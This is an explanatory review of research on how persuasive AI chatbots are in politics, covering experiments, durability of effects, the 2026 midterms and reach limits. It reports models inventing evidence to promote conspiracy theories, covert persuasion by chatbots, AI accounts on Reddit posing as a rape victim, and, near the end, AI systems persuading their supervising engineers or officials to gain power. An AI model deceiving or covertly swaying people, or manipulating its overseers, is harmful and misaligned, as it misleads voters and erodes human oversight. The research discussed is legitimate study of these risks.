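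The last of the four experiments measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity that the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. This was real money, but it was a small sum that participants had only just received, and persuading someone to vote for the other party may be much harder.

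### How long the effects last

Governor Perry's television advertisements lost their effect within a week. The effects of chatbots have faded more slowly, though the follow-ups vary in length.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), tuition policy | 5 weeks | roughly 40% to 57%, depending on the measure |
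| Lin and colleagues, elections | more than a month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), UK issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Politeness to the researchers probably doesn't explain a difference that lasts most of a year. But the remaining effect is small, and the effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. In the tuition study, the video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's, so lasting effects are not unique to AI.

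### False claims and conspiracy theories

In the 2025 UK study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In fact-checking, 81 percent of all claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when the prompt emphasized information and 78 percent when it didn't. When every setting was chosen to maximize persuasion, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and the share of inaccurate claims was 30 percent, compared with 16 percent in the average version.

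The falsehoods did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. However, participants were poor at spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how much of a persuader's information was wrong and whether participants thought their partner had lied.

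The errors may also favor one side. In all three countries Lin's team studied, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In comments quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that this happened even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate deception in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with safeguards, was about as effective in both directions.

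Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points and left the model nearly as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories. This was partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against it instead. Belief still rose somewhat because a model can mislead with true facts by leaving out their context.

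This safeguard works only if the model's operator wants it. When Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Klapper expected persuasion to work on people like these participants, who had no firm opinion to defend. Committed skeptics might have moved much less.

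### What the experiments have in common

All of these studies recruited people who agreed to take part, usually for pay, and then showed them a persuasive message. In the 2026 UK experiments, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Campaigns rarely get that much of a voter's attention, and the people hardest to interest in politics are the least likely to sign up for such a study.

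The experimental setting probably accounts for a good part of the effects. A 200-word text is not very different from a leaflet, yet it moved opinion by more than 6 points in the 2025 UK study, while real leaflets have a near-zero effect. Some of this gap reflects the difference between issues and candidates, and much of the rest may be the usual gap between survey and field experiments.

Most participants also heard only one side. In a campaign, a voter who has talked with one party's chatbot may later see the other party's advertisements, ask a friend or talk with a rival chatbot. Costello's team came closest to testing this. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims before participants left. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

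## The case that AI will run into the same limits

A message changes a vote only if the voter receives it and then accepts it. Chen and colleagues took this two-step account from John Zaller when they compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Most other chatbot experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. People who think fears of AI persuasion are overblown usually focus on reach, the share of the intended audience that receives a message and pays attention to it. In their view, even a chatbot that argues better than a champion debater will change few votes if hardly anyone wants to talk with it.

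### From leaflets to AI

Simon and Altay (2025) make this case at length in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They cite Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero and add evidence on online advertising, which was scarce in 2018. In one experiment, an eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters produced only small differences in turnout. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

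Simon and Altay also argue that voters are hard to reach in a crowded media market, and that party loyalty and social background influence votes more than AI content does. They describe most of this as settled knowledge. They think people should be skeptical of the next prediction of an AI disaster, because the one predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

This reasoning works well for AI-generated advertisements, since voters can ignore an ad no matter who or what made it. It is weaker for conversations, which the advertising experiments did not test. A year later, Simon (2026) accepted in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that models had become very persuasive, but still thought this ability might be hard to turn into influence outside experiments.

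The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about faked images and recordings. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they classified every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. For the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Even the robocall that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary was a recording that a human impersonator could have made.

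Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that distribution is the bottleneck. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but someone still has to distribute it, and the people most likely to consume it already agree with it. This is close to what Klapper wrote about selective exposure and reinforcement. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have missed many cases, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 cases. Neither list would be likely to include private conversations with chatbots.

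In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models in general. They expect that AI will reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will still consume little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. One of them, Yamil Velez, later helped test this with a chatbot that people used for two months.

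### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

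Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the covert effect was 1 percentage point and the overt effect was 21 points. The large overt effect shows that people were willing to change their minds about this policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

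The covert effect may have been small because the chatbot had to slip its arguments in, which weakened them, or because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot and so heard few arguments. If the second reason is right, an operator could seek more influence by having the chatbot raise the subject itself. The study's design did not allow this, since the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up.

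The covert estimate is probably imprecise too. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. The true effect could be zero or somewhat larger than 0.034. The experiment also covered one policy for two months, and it measured opinions rather than votes. It cannot show what would happen if a popular chatbot pushed all its users in one direction for years, as Fox News did with its viewers.

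Chatbots may have even less effect when they aren't told to persuade. In experiments from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side moved people about 3.5 points toward it, but the same models had no detectable effect when they simply provided information. That null result is fairly strong because the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

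### The 2026 midterms

US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90 percent of the ads.

Such totals are minimums because trackers can miss AI-generated ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, finds these ads through disclaimers, news reports and its own coders. In *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), it reported that 78 percent of the spending it had found by early September went to ads with no AI disclaimer, so it may have missed many others.

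Republicans then lost heavily. In NPR's post-election report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), Republican strategists told Maham Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas.

The losses are weak evidence that AI advertising failed, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads. Polls pointed to large Republican losses before election day, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Republicans pour billions into ads amid midterm wipeout fears*, so a national swing could easily have hidden a small benefit from the ads. A party that expects to lose may also be more willing to try something new, such as AI advertising.

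AI-generated ads were also a small part of the campaign. Cameron puts total ad spending at $11.2 billion, and the Wesleyan Media Project's count in *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) had just passed $7 billion. Known AI-generated ads therefore made up only about 2 or 3 percent of the total.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli makes a better argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Tadepalli reasons that if AI ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Comparing results with polls partly accounts for the national swing, because the polls should already have captured most of it. But polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The comparison would also miss any effect of earlier ads,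 because the polls would already have picked it up.

None of this evidence covers chatbots, which some campaigns used to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give them approved material and let them hold thousands of conversations a day, sometimes only to learn what voters care about and sometimes to change their minds. According to one campaign's figures, which Tadepalli cites from this article, 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

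### How many votes could a texting campaign change?

Chatbots can change an election only if they reach enough people, so their effect depends heavily on how many people reply. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of a state Supreme Court candidate. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent. A vendor quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gave a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent.

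The table is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Wisconsin. The cautious case uses the Wisconsin reply rate, the 4-point shift toward Kamala Harris in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that 36 percent of the effect remained after a month. The generous case uses the top of the vendor's range and the 10-point shifts from Canada and Poland, and assumes no decay.

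| Illustration | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who receive a text | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Share who reply | 0.9% | 10% |
| Votes changed per 100 conversations | 4 | 10 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 36% | 100% |
| **Votes changed** | **about 140** | **11,000** |

If each of these voters switches from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by twice as many votes, which is about 280 in the cautious case and 22,000 in the generous one. In an election with 3 million voters, a margin of 0.7 points is 21,000 votes. The generous case would be just enough to change the result, while the cautious case would fall far short.

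Both estimates are probably too high. They assume that a one-point shift on the 100-point scale changes one vote in a hundred, but it may change far fewer. They also treat every reply as a full conversation, while NPR's vendor said only 10 to 20 percent of people who replied exchanged ten or more texts. Counting only 20 percent of replies cuts the generous estimate to 2,200 votes.

The reply rate accounts for the largest part of the difference between the two cases. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would double the number of votes, but raising the reply rate from 0.9 to 10 percent would multiply that number by eleven. This supports the skeptics' emphasis on reach.

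### Will people choose to talk politics with a chatbot?

People seem reluctant to talk with a campaign's chatbot. David Rand, a senior author of Lin and colleagues' election experiments, has called getting people to engage with chatbots a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them through either a person or a chatbot. People judged outreach by AI more harshly. The study measured reactions to a description, but the low reply rates in Wisconsin and in the CBS report also suggest reluctance.

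Voters are more willing to consult a chatbot they already use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Fifteen percent of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to polling that Higher Ground Labs published in *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026). Another 62 percent planned to use Google search, which now puts AI summaries above the results.

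The reach argument doesn't apply to voters who ask chatbots about elections, because they start the conversation and want an answer. They are also likely to ask about primaries and local races, where campaign messages have had larger effects. So the older research gives less reason to expect small effects here than in presidential elections. However, chatbot companies, rather than campaigns, control the answers. If the chatbots only inform, as most are supposed to, the null result for ordinary information suggests that their effect on opinion will often be small.

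### Close races and rival persuaders

Critics of Simon and Altay could accept that AI's effects are small and still worry, because small effects can decide close elections. But so can leaflets, rain on election day and a candidate's bad debate. AI would be a special threat only if one side gained more from it than the other.

Both parties can rent the same models, so their gains may largely cancel out, as Zaller argued for ordinary campaigns. The Facebook and Instagram experiment removed both parties' ads, so its null result could mean either that the ads had no effect or that they offset each other. But voters who spend 15 minutes with one party's chatbot may not have time for the other's, in which case the party that reaches them first keeps its advantage.

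Cancellation is least likely when the influence comes from the chatbot itself, because a campaign cannot respond inside a voter's private conversation with a company's assistant the way it can answer an opponent's ads. If an assistant had a consistent lean and moved tens of millions of users by even 1 point, as in the covert experiment, the total effect could be larger than that of most campaigns. Researchers have not observed this so far.

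### Harm without conversion

The minimal effects hypothesis is about whether messages change attitudes and votes, so it is of little use for judging other kinds of harm. One is that people may stop believing real evidence. In 2024, a claim that genuine photographs of crowds greeting Harris were AI fakes went viral (Atlantic Council, 2024). A politician can use this doubt to dismiss an embarrassing recording, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. In an experiment with 897 Canadians, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found in *Echoes of Doubt* that just giving people information about generative AI made them less inclined to believe news. Warnings about AI fakes may therefore add to people's doubts about real evidence.

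Nyhan and colleagues doubt that AI will transform public opinion, but they expect governments that control its development to build their preferred narratives into it. Field experiments in competitive US elections are a poor guide to the effects of such control, because Klapper limited his claim that the media reinforce existing opinions to places where the media carry both sides.

The evidence on coordinated fake accounts fits the skeptical view better. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some operators had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report is from 2024, so it doesn't rule out that later operations succeeded. Tadepalli also describes hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favor of letting the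 chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. But the accounts could still have had an effect if lawmakers mistook them for public opinion.

### Why the experiments and the world differ

Tadepalli and a researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, both think AI has been more persuasive in experiments than outside them, but they give different explanations. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their opinions strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to win people's attention and trust, and arguing better does not help much with either.

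In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought, Linch (2026) places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships, deceiving people and capturing their attention. Linch bases this estimate more on the lack of visible effects in the world than on the experiments. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, because researchers follow ethical rules that a malicious user would ignore.

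Linch gives the example of a covert experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In an earlier OpenAI test, raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. On the live forum, the Zurich accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. They did this partly by lying about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor.

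This is good evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment, but weaker evidence against Tadepalli, because those users had asked for counterarguments and so had already given the persuader their attention. Another explanation for the gap is that few people have tried very hard. Most of the AI money in the midterms went to ads, and AI text canvassing was still new.

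### Persuading a few key people

Some AI-safety researchers worry less about voters than about an AI system, or a person using one, gaining power by persuading a small number of people, such as the engineers who supervise the system or the officials who decide what it may do. Tadepalli describes a related scenario in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself convinces humans to act for it.

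Experiments on voters offer little reassurance about AI systems persuading individual engineers or officials. An average effect close to zero is compatible with a large effect on a few people, and an engineer who works with an AI system all day gives it far more attention than a voter gives a text message. But engineers and officials usually know more about the decisions they make than voters know about candidates, and some are trained to spot manipulation.

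Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested something closer to this situation. They had 50 specialists in causal inference (the study of cause and effect in data) analyze a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

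Both options were reasonable, so the experts may have seen no reason to object, and they might have resisted advice they thought was wrong. But the agent's leanings on those four decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations on whether to expand or end the policy. When the researchers asked the experts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.
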